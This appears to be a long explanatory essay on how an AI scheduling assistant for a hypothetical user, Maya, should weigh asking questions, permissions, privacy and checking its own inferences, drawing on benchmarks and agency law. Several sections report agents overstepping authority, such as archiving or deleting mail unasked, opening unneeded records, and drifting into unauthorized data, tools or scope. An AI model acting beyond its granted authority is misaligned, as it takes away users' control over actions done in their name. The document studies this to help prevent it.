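REVOIR decides whether to ask each time, without special training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead trained a small model, CIGAsk, to make that decision. To teach it when to ask, they gave it 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and deducted 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request. To teach it what to ask, they used a second model, kept fixed during training, to measure how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct final answer.

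The wording of a clarifying question matters. In one example, a user wanted to know a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without CIGAsk's training asked for more context, the user just repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

On questions about financial tables, CIGAsk asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset were ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, CIGAsk would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, and about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The same base model did worse when a prompt simply let it choose whether to ask, because it asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones.

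*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six ways of supporting people's control over their own future, including asking clarifying questions. For clarifying questions, every model received 500 simulated requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. Another model marked the responses out of ten and took off four points if the questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the newest, scored between 62% and 81%.

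Every request was incomplete and the test did not penalize questions, so a model that always asked could score very well but might be unbearable as Maya's assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on reasonable assumptions, and they warn against treating the scores as a target. The habit of asking can also be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell when almost anything was added to the request, such as a word limit.

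### Searching, waiting and timing

The assistant can also search Maya's mail for the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that her mail shows which meeting she would keep, and that searching lowers the value of the result by 0.05. Searching first and asking only if that fails has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.80, which is better than asking straight away.

Searching first isn't always best, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Each agent can search records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with useful work left may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works, whereas searching would take time away from that work. It can also search while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

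In one example, the option to withdraw a question raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowered the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the work finished sooner. Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that an agent that asks less isn't necessarily better. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, neither of which would be quite true for Maya.

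They also proved that an agent can't tell from its own task alone how soon its question deserves an answer. For instance, suppose one question is urgent but probably answerable from the records, and another is less urgent but harder to look up. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third question that only the person can answer is also waiting, it may be better to answer the less urgent one first and let the agent with the urgent one search the records.

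Sometimes the assistant should wait before asking or searching. On Monday, there may be a 40% chance that the director will move the review by Wednesday, which would remove the clash. Waiting until Wednesday and asking only if the clash remains has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.82, compared with 0.7 for asking on Monday. But asking on Wednesday gives somebody short notice. If that lowers the value to Maya by more than 0.2, the assistant should ask on Monday.

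An assistant should also keep its options open while it waits. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the assistant learns the person's goal only after a delay. The solution balances expected reward against the assistant's ability to serve a range of possible goals later. Maya's assistant could keep an hour free on Friday for whichever meeting has to move.

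Once the assistant starts work, a late answer can lose most of its value. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. In a test of short tasks with software tools, these were the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
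|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Agents could partly make up for a missing data source by exploring, but a wrong goal affected everything they did. Telling them about the data source late was worse than not telling them at all. Some of these results come from few tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

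When the agents could decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions, they rarely asked early. In simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old, so newer agents may time their questions better. The assistant should ask Maya which meeting she wants to keep before it writes to the student or looks for a room on Friday, because that question is about her goal.

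The assistant also has to consider what Maya is doing. Horvitz found that the longer a message was, the more time people spent on it before they wanted help with scheduling, up to a limit, so LookOut timed its offers to match. If someone ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when it estimated that the person probably wanted help.

### Putting the question to Maya

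The assistant could ask Maya, "On Thursday at 15:00, should I keep the budget review and offer your student Friday at 10:00, or keep the student and send your figures to the review?" She can answer in a word and see what happens to the person who loses the slot. This is better than asking, "Who matters more to you, your director or your student?" The answer to that question might not settle what to do on Thursday, because it would leave out the deadline and the figures.

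Dong and colleagues limit their agent to questions with a fixed set of answers, partly because it can then simulate every possible reply. But a fixed list may lack the answer Maya wants, such as sending her deputy to the review, so the assistant should also let her suggest something else. Asking her to choose between two real alternatives also has an advantage over asking her to approve a plan, because she can't respond with an automatic yes.

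Asking questions in a batch reduces the burden of each one. Suppose a single question has a burden of 0.3, of which 0.2 is the interruption and 0.1 is the effort of answering. Five separate questions add up to 1.5, but five asked together add up to 0.7, or 0.14 each, because they interrupt only once. The threshold for acting without asking then rises from 0.94 to 0.97, so an assistant that saves its questions for one daily conversation should ask more of them. The executives who went through the day's mail with their assistants did much the same. But urgent questions can't wait, and Maya may read a long list less carefully.

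A general rule could save her from answering the same question every month. Suppose five similar clashes are coming up. Asking about each one yields 5 × 0.7, or 3.5. The assistant could instead ask once whether students should come first whenever a thesis is due within two weeks. Suppose this question takes her more thought, which subtracts 0.6, and the rule is right 90% of the time. The total is then 5 × 0.5 − 0.6, or 1.9, if the assistant makes final moves, and 3.65 if it only prepares drafts. Final moves would yield more than asking about each clash only if the rule were right more than 96% of the time.

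General rules are therefore most useful where mistakes are easy to undo. The study of AI-written email also suggested that people describe their priorities less accurately in general than in particular cases. The assistant may do best to ask about Thursday first, then ask whether the answer should apply to other students with deadlines, and store any exceptions she mentions with the rule.

Forgetting Maya's answer would be worse than asking for it, because she would surely tire of an assistant that asked about thesis deadlines every week. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 people who use language models at least five days a week about the corrections they type most often. One complained of "retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The survey is too small to show how common this is.

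Questions about family need more care, but the assistant rarely needs Maya to rank her daughter against her director. It can ask about events instead, for example whether the school meeting could move if the funder visits that day. It can also ask which meetings it should never move, so that Maya can protect the school meetings without comparing people.

That question could save a lot of observation. Suppose Maya would put school meetings on the list 90% of the time if they are truly fixed, and 20% of the time if they are merely very important. If she does list them, the odds that they are fixed would increase 4.5 times, raising the assistant's earlier estimate from 56% to 85%. It would take about 31 ordinary clashes in which she kept the meetings to provide the same evidence. She may call something fixed simply to avoid discussing it, and the assistant should usually respect that too.

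### When questions stop working

People who face too many questions stop reading them, so a model that asks too little may not improve by asking more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had approved actions automatically. Some people switch to a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so reading it would have helped little.

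The same could happen to Maya. Suppose her assistant is 88% sure that she would keep the review, and asks her to approve moving the student. If she reads the request properly, she gets the right result, worth 1. If she approves it without reading, she gets whatever the assistant would have done anyway, worth 0.4. If she reads only half the requests, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant would achieve the same by acting alone, so she gains nothing from being asked.

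Asking for a single approval at the end doesn't solve this. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that people usually dealt with an agent's mistakes by going through everything it had done from the beginning. Six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control of the agent at any time. The paper recommends that designers schedule confirmations based on how accurate the agent is and how long it takes to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. For Maya, one time to confirm would be just before the assistant tells the student that their meeting has moved.

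*Proactive Service Agents* suggests giving each kind of burden on the user, such as interruptions and questions, its own budget. A fixed number of questions a day would keep the assistant from asking Maya too many, but the assistant might use the last one on a lunch booking an hour before her director calls a meeting. When the budget is nearly gone, the assistant should raise its threshold for how valuable a question must be before it asks.

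The assistant still has good reason to ask occasionally when it could act alone. At 95% confidence, a final move yields 0.75 and a question 0.70. Asking gives up only 0.05 and shows the assistant what Maya would have chosen, which it could not learn by moving the meeting itself. It should save such questions for quiet days and give little weight to any approval that arrives two seconds after the question.

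## Why a known preference is not permission

Suppose Maya's assistant correctly infers that she would keep Thursday's meeting with her student and send her figures to the budget review instead of attending. It writes to the director to say so. Maya had meant to tell the director herself, because she missed a review last month too. The assistant overstepped even though it was right about her preference, because she had let it arrange her meetings but had never let it turn down her director.

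The user's priority ranking helps the assistant predict which outcome she wants. The authorization scope is the set of actions she has permitted it to take. More evidence about her ranking could raise the assistant's confidence in that prediction from 88% to 99% without authorizing any new action.

Maya has practical reasons to keep her preferences and her permission separate. Suppose the assistant acts without permission whenever it is 95% sure she would approve, and does so 40 times a month. If its confidence is accurate, she would reject about two of those actions. If it is right only 85% of the time, she would reject about six, and she couldn't tell the difference without checking its work. A rule that it never declines the director's meetings protects her in both cases. She may also have to answer for what it does in her name, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang,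 Li and colleagues, 2026) points out about professional work.

### What agency law adds

Courts have long used agency law to decide what one person may do on behalf of another. It applies here only as an analogy, because a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense (Kleinberger, 2011).

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules in the United States. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes "that the principal wishes the agent so to act". A good prediction of Maya's wishes isn't enough, because the belief has to rest on what the principal has said or done towards the agent, and those words or actions have to express consent to the agent's acting. When Maya keeps one meeting and moves another, she shows how she treats her director and her student, but she hasn't told the assistant that it may do the same.

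An agent's actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do (express authority) and whatever is necessary or incidental to that (implied authority). In an example from Open Casebook's online textbook *Agency* (2025), someone told to drive a package across the country may also buy petrol on the way. An agent hired to buy rare books may sign the purchase contract, but not if the seller has added a clause requiring the buyer to arbitrate claims about being bullied at school. Likewise, if Maya writes, "Find the student another time this week," the assistant may check both calendars and write to the student, but it may not also cancel next week's meeting.

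Past dealings can widen implied authority. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990), a church had hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. On earlier jobs, it had let him hire his brother Sam as a helper. This time the church elders had someone else in mind, but nobody told Bill he had to use that person. He hired Sam, who fell from a ladder half an hour into the job and broke his arm. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky held that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam, partly because one person couldn't paint the interior alone. The court called similar past practice one of the most important factors.

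Bill therefore had permission to do something the elders did not prefer, which is the reverse of Maya's case. If Maya has let her assistant move one-to-one meetings for months, it could reasonably think it may move another. But the court relied on permission for similar acts, so Maya's permission to move those meetings would not extend to declining a budget review.

Silence alone doesn't widen actual authority in this way. *Ophthalmic Surgeons, Ltd. v. Paychex, Inc.* (First Circuit, 2011) involved a medical practice whose office manager arranged its payroll through an outside company. Between 2001 and 2006, she had the company pay her $233,159 more than her salary. The company sent the practice reports of every payment but addressed them to her, and the owner said he never saw them. The court found that she had no actual authority to order the extra payments, because the practice had never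 told her to.

The manager did have apparent authority, so the practice lost its case against the payroll company. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. The outsider's belief must come from something the principal did or failed to do. The agent's own acts can never be enough, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*. Here, the practice had made the manager its payroll contact and never objected to her orders.

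Suppose Maya lets her assistant deal with the director's secretary for a year and never objects. The secretary could reasonably assume that Maya will honor whatever the assistant arranges, and might hold her to a change she never permitted. The assistant shouldn't treat the secretary's trust as permission from Maya.

Under the rules set out by the American Law Institute, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent, even if the principal has said nothing. If Maya said in October that the assistant could move student meetings freely, it should doubt whether this still applies nine days before a thesis is due. Here, its estimate of her priorities gives it a reason to hold back. The estimate can also help the assistant choose between permitted actions or understand an unclear instruction, but it can't replace her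 consent to a new kind of action.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues give an example close to Maya's situation. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, so a test for harm alone would count this as safe.

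AuthorizationBench, a test published in October 2026, has 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and health care. The tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and one or more actions that the user has not authorized. The software still lets the agent take those actions, because being able to delete a file doesn't mean having permission to delete it. The agent can also consult a simulated user, who refuses proposals that go too far but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

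Four models attempted every task at both low and high reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completing a task was not a sign of good behaviour.

Across 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6%). Developers usually focus on attackers, so they may underestimate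 how much protection Maya's assistant needs during a routine rush to clear her inbox.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and area of work, but asking may not have caused all of the difference, because agents may be more likely to ask when a task's limits are easy to notice. The simulated user also read every question and never got tired of them, unlike people who approve requests automatically.

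Maya's own assistant might overstep in far fewer than a fifth of its tasks in ordinary use, because the researchers started from cases that had gone wrong and built pressure into each task. But they counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so the score would miss any others.

### Reading more than the task needs

An assistant can overstep without changing anything, by opening records it doesn't need. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, email and health care. For each request, the paper identified the smallest set of software tools that would satisfy its literal words. "Check my balance" needs one tool, so an agent that also opens the transaction history and the savings account oversteps by this standard.

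On average, all seven models used more tools than the literal request required, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many. They used almost exactly the minimum when requests were precise, but 2.7 times the minimum when the same requests were vague. Maya's assistant will probably just look up the date if she asks when the thesis is due, but it may read the student's file, the director's recent mail and her own medical appointments if she asks for help getting ready for Thursday.

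Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain this with a simple rule, though they don't claim that the models actually calculate it. An agent should open a record if the probability that the task needs it is above

threshold = cost of opening it unnecessarily ÷ (that cost + cost of missing something needed)

If missing something seems four times as bad as opening a record unnecessarily, the agent would open any record with more than a 20% chance of being needed. Given ten records that each have a 25% chance, it would open all ten, and on average seven or eight would be unnecessary. Maya could raise that threshold by making clear that she minds unnecessary reading.

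*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, using 648 tasks that each offer a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. It distinguishes four kinds of drift. In Maya's case, the assistant might read her deputy's mail (data), use a payment account to book a room (tools), rearrange next week as well (scope), or keep watching the student's calendar after the meeting has moved (time). Unnecessary data collection was the most common kind, and it mostly happened in the first half of a run.

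These are the results for four of the 13 models:

| Model | Finished the task | Drifted | Finished without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

Models that finished more tasks generally drifted more. Llama 4 Maverick's low drift rate isn't a reason to choose it, since an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep its authority. But Ministral finished fewer tasks than Claude overall and more within its authority, so a manager who looked only at finished work would choose the wrong model.

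Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and its drift rates depend on how they chose the tasks. They normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a planned shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the two models used in those trials, later had the highest drift rate, at 61%. In 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without drifting, so agents could complete most tasks without overstepping. However, a person who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70%.

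### The case for anticipation

If an assistant overstepped whenever it did more than a request literally asked for, much of what makes an assistant good would count as overstepping. Employers expect a secretary to do more than that. When Maya asks for a train ticket to a conference, she would probably like the assistant to check when the first session starts. OpenAI advertises its Dots as finding ways to help before anyone asks, and people who buy such an agent presumably want this.

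Zhang, Wan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They distinguish the literal scope of a request from what the user would prefer and from what the rules of a workplace or the law allow. To see how far the first two differ, they had people judge 340 of the unnecessary tool calls:

| Wording of the request | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted | Calls judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | None | 7% | 93% | 30 |
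| Moderate | 8% | 13% | 79% | 105 |
| Vague | 16% | 20% | 64% | 205 |
| All | 12% | 17% | 71% | 340 |

The literal standard was therefore too strict for some calls, but the models were bad at anticipating what people wanted. Even after vague requests, people welcomed fewer than one in six of the extra calls. However, these people were judging invented requests, and an assistant that had worked with Maya for a year might be much better at guessing what she wants.

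Even an assistant that correctly guesses what its principal wants sometimes needs someone else's permission to do it. Maya might like to know whether her student is ill before deciding about Thursday, and the assistant might be able to open the student's health file. If her institute forbids opening it, Maya can't authorize the assistant to do so.

The literal wording of her request is also a poor definition of what she has permitted. Agency law allows for context and incidental steps, and an assistant should too. Checking when the conference starts is incidental to buying the train ticket, but booking her a dinner with an old friend in the same city isn't, even if she would enjoy it. She loses very little if the assistant suggests the dinner and lets her decide. If she keeps agreeing to the same suggestion, she can permit that kind of action in advance.

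A developer's general guidance can't set these limits for Maya. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says it doesn't fully fit some models built for specialised uses. Even guidance that fitted perfectly couldn't record that Maya lets her assistant move one-to-one meetings but not committee meetings.

### What a declined invitation reveals

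An assistant that acts on Maya's ranking can harm other people as well as Maya. Suppose it writes to the student, "Maya has to move your meeting because the budget review takes priority." This may be true, but it tells a student nine days from a deadline that their meeting ranks below the budget review. If the director's meeting has to move instead, a message that mentions the student could hurt Maya's standing, and perhaps the student's.

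Leaving out the reason helps only up to a point, because colleagues can infer Maya's priorities in much the same way her assistant does. Suppose the assistant moves low-priority people's meetings in 60% of weeks and high-priority people's in 10%. A colleague who starts with even odds of being low-priority, and whose meeting is moved two weeks in a row, can work out that the odds are now 36 to 1. If the calendar is shared, the colleague may also see who got the hour.

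A calendar can also reveal more sensitive facts. A weekly appointment that never moves might be therapy, and a series of meetings at a school might mean that a child is in trouble. If the assistant explains that Maya is seeing her daughter's teacher, it discloses something about the daughter, who hasn't agreed to that. The American Law Institute's rules forbid an agent to pass on the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. Maya's assistant should be equally careful with what her mail reveals about other people, such as a medical reason the student once gave for moving a meeting.

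Saying nothing also makes scheduling harder, because other people need some information to find a time that suits everyone. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CalBench*, using groups of five AI agents that each managed a private calendar. The agents had to schedule five meetings one after another, each with three participants, and could move existing commitments to make room. In half of the 90 tasks, some commitments were more disruptive to move than others. The privacy measure assumes that an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a given hour is taken. If a message makes the observer 90% sure of the right answer, the privacy loss for that hour is 0.4.

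These are results for three of the seven models in the tasks with varying disruption, where lower is better in the last three columns:

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable disruption | Unfairness of the burden | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.49 |

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little but caused the most avoidable disruption and shared the burden least fairly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners couldn't tell which changes would be hard for the person it represented. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and still did best on both disruption and fairness. Which information an agent reveals evidently matters more than how much it reveals. The agents worked in mixed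 groups, though, so Llama may have benefited from partners that revealed more.

The trade-off was starker in simple scheduling programs without language models. One that shared the full cost of every hour scheduled all the meetings. Another, set for maximum privacy, revealed nothing by the benchmark's measure but scheduled only 49% of them.

Zou and colleagues saw no agent disclose what a private appointment was about. This is encouraging, but the agents had instructions to keep such details from people outside the meeting and to describe difficulty only in general terms. The benchmark also didn't test how people react to a declined invitation. Maya's assistant can take the same approach and write, "Thursday at 15:00 would be hard to move, but Friday at 10:00 is easy," without saying what is happening on Thursday.

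### Setting limits that work

Maya doesn't need to approve every action separately. For conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, the American Law Institute lets a principal consent either to a specific act or to a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the work. She could give her assistant permissions in the same form:

| Type of action | Permission |
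|---|---|
| Read the calendar entries and messages needed to resolve a clash | Always |
| Hold a free hour or draft a message that only Maya can see | Always |
| Move a one-to-one meeting with someone in her group to another day that week | Yes, unless that person has a deadline within two weeks |
| Move or decline anything the director has called | Ask each time |
| Mention family, health or another person's meeting | Only in words Maya has approved |

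Under these permissions, the assistant can't resolve Thursday's conflict on its own, whichever meeting it expects Maya to keep. It can hold Friday at 10:00, draft a message to the student and another to the director, and ask her which to send. She can remove the hold and discard the drafts, because nobody else has seen them.

The list should be as exact as possible. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that when the instructions named exactly the permitted tools, models stayed within their authority and still used almost all the tools they needed. When the list allowed extra tools, the number the models used rose roughly in proportion to the number allowed. Writing an exact list for every request would take Maya longer than answering her own mail, so she should write one only for the records and actions she cares about most.

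An assistant can check its own plan before it starts. Asking models to justify each planned tool call increased the unnecessary exposure of personal data by 9%. Having them remove the calls that the request didn't justify reduced it by 36%, and doing both reduced it by 43%. The models also used fewer of the tools they needed, 89% instead of 94%.

Where the software allows it, Maya should back up her most important limits with technical ones, such as letting the assistant read her mail but not send it. Then the assistant can't send a message even if it wrongly concludes that it has permission.

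The assistant also needs a way to gain broader permissions. After Maya has approved six similar moves, it could ask, "May I move one-to-one meetings like these without checking first?" Asking is safer than assuming that her approvals amount to standing permission. If she agrees, the assistant should send her a weekly list of what it did under that permission, kept short so that she reads it. In the payroll case, full reports existed for six years but did not protect the owner, who never saw them.

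A standing permission can also cover the wording of messages to other people. The assistant could write to either the student or the director, "Maya can't make Thursday at 15:00. Would Friday at 10:00 work for you?" Using the same words for everyone keeps her ranking out of the tone and content, and giving no reason avoids inventing an excuse that she would later have to remember. If the director asks why, the assistant should pass the question to Maya.

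## Detecting a wrong inference

A misinference is a belief about Maya's priorities that she would reject on reflection. Some misinferences come to light quickly because they lead to a draft she dislikes, but others affect only things she never sees. Suppose the student's thesis were due in six months instead of nine days. Maya's permissions would then let her assistant move the student's weekly meeting to another day without asking. If the assistant wrongly thought the meeting mattered little to her, it could do this for months without exceeding those permissions.

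### Why mistakes stay hidden

If people never open the spam folder, a spam filter gets feedback only on the mail it lets through. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that this can severely impair programs that learn by correcting their mistakes. Maya will complain about a pointless newsletter left in her inbox but not about an archived message she never saw, so an assistant that learns only from her complaints will archive more and more.

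An assistant that waits for complaints will hear mostly from people with the standing to make them. Others may notice that they were passed over but have little reason to speak up. The student will probably assume that Maya is busy, and it is awkward to complain to a supervisor about her calendar. If the director were passed over, the director's secretary would phone within the hour.

The engineers can also misread users' silence. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen argued that Google's filter must be precise because Gmail users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. But they also acknowledged that many users hardly ever look there to report mistakes, and those users would be just as quiet if the filter were terrible. Even when Maya sees a suggestion and ignores it, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* points out that she may just have been busy or talking to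 someone.

### Learning from its own calendar

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Maya ranks the director above the student. A move within the same week is easy to undo, so the assistant gives the student's hour to the director five weeks in a row. Maya made none of these choices, but if the assistant later treats the five calendar entries as hers, each one multiplies the odds by 2.7, and it ends up more than 99% sure that she ranks the director higher.

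Keeping track of who made each change prevents this mistake, but the assistant's changes can also influence what Maya does later. After two months, the student may stop asking for Thursdays, and Maya may start offering that hour to other people. She makes those choices herself, but in a week that the assistant arranged. Habit and the order of her inbox already distort her records, and the assistant's decisions distort them further.

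Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of loop with communities of 100 users. Each user picked items based on how much they expected to enjoy them and how high the recommender had listed them. The recommenders were trained once in one version and retrained every round in another, using all earlier choices, including those their own lists had influenced. The loop made users behave more alike without making them better off, and repeated training strengthened the effect. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's.

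The same loop can bias an evaluation. Chaney and colleagues warn that when researchers test recommenders on past choices, the results favour systems similar to the one that influenced those choices. If Maya checked her assistant against last spring's calendar, its inferences would appear very accurate because it had arranged much of that calendar itself.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a real short-video service that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%, overall use rose by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

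According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it received too little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign accidentally supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing more celebrity videos afterwards. This probably made its predictions more accurate, but watching celebrities at 3 a.m. may well be an impulse that people regret.

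Maya's assistant could break its feedback loop more gently by using the questions it occasionally asks her when it could act alone. It should choose the weeks for these questions at random, so that its existing beliefs don't determine which clashes she settles.

### Predictions made in advance

The assistant can test its inferences by writing down what it thinks Maya will choose, and how sure it is, before she decides. She shouldn't see the prediction first, because she might go along with it. The assistant should also compare its record with that of a crude rule, such as always keeping the director's meeting.

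If that rule is right 70% of the time, an assistant that is no better would still get at least 16 of 20 predictions right about 24% of the time, so one good month is weak evidence that the assistant is better than the rule. The test can reveal a wrong ranking but can miss a wrong reason. For example, an assistant that mistakes Maya's duty to sign off figures for deference to the director would still predict every budget review correctly. The test also covers only the decisions Maya still makes herself.

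Written predictions also allow a check of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the assistant is right. Here is an invented record of 110 predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 80% | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The assistant is well calibrated except when it is most confident. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because an assistant that was right 95% of the time would make eight or more mistakes in 40 predictions less than once in a thousand tries. With the utilities used earlier for Thursday, the assistant should act without asking when it is more than 94% sure, so it would act alone in exactly the cases where it is overconfident. A final move that is right only 80% of the time has an expected value of 0, compared with 0.7 for a question.

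*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Its software, GUM, read 200 emails from each of 18 people and wrote statements about each person, for example that they probably travelled often. Participants judged 76% of the statements correct, about the same as for two simpler versions of the software (74% and 73%).

The versions differed much more on the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The full version scored 0.17, and a version that could not search its earlier statements scored 0.36. The version without search did worse than stating 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The full version did only slightly better than stating 76% every time, which would score about 0.18, so its stated probabilities were little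 help in telling its right statements from its wrong ones. Its errors were mostly on the cautious side, which for Maya would mean extra questions rather than unwanted moves.

An assistant can also be well calibrated on average and wrong about particular people. Suppose it is 90% sure in every clash, and is right in all the clashes it settles for the director but only 80% of those it settles for the student. If there are equally many of each, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence exactly. Maya's assistant should check its calibration separately for the people and kinds of work she cares about most.

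### Falling errors and alarms

If the assistant is learning, it should make fewer mistakes over time, so Li and colleagues compared errors early and late in their simulated year. With a real person, corrections can also fall because the person notices fewer of the mistakes. Suppose the assistant makes ten mistakes every month. Maya catches 80% of them in January, when it is new, and 20% in June, when she is used to it. Her corrections drop from eight a month to two even though the assistant has learned nothing.

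Errors can also increase because Maya's priorities have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) treats such changes as a distinct source of error in an agent's memory.

Alarms can catch such changes sooner than a yearly comparison. If the assistant is 95% sure of each choice, one surprise in 20 is normal. Three surprises in five choices should happen only about 0.1% of the time, which is a good reason to stop and ask. The assistant should also watch for sudden changes in its own behaviour. If it showed Maya 15 of the student's messages last month and three this month, it should tell her, even if each decision looked reasonable.

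Sudden new inferences are also worth checking. One GUM participant found a confident statement about an interest that was based entirely on a phishing email. The software could require more than a single message from a stranger before treating something as an interest.

Some alarms will be false, however. If the assistant checks 30 people every month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, Maya can expect three or four a year. Alarms also miss an inference that was wrong from the start, because nothing changes to trigger them.

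### Changing the name and nothing else

Maya could test how much the sender's identity matters to the assistant by taking an old request and changing only the sender's name or title. If the assistant offers a slot when a deputy director asks "Could we find ten minutes this week?" but not when a student does, the title made the difference. Whether that is a mistake depends on what Maya wants, which she should decide before she sees the results. She may want titles to count for budget questions but not for short requests.

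Models sometimes give different answers to identical input, so the test needs a baseline. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage by language models, measured this variation by running 500 unchanged patient descriptions through one model twice. It also separately tested changing only the patient's gender, only the name, and both. If Maya's assistant changes 8% of its decisions when nothing changes and 12% when the title changes, only about four points of that 12% probably come from the title.

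Swapping only one kind of cue isn't enough. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier research with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. Maya therefore needs to vary signatures, affiliations and writing styles as well as titles.

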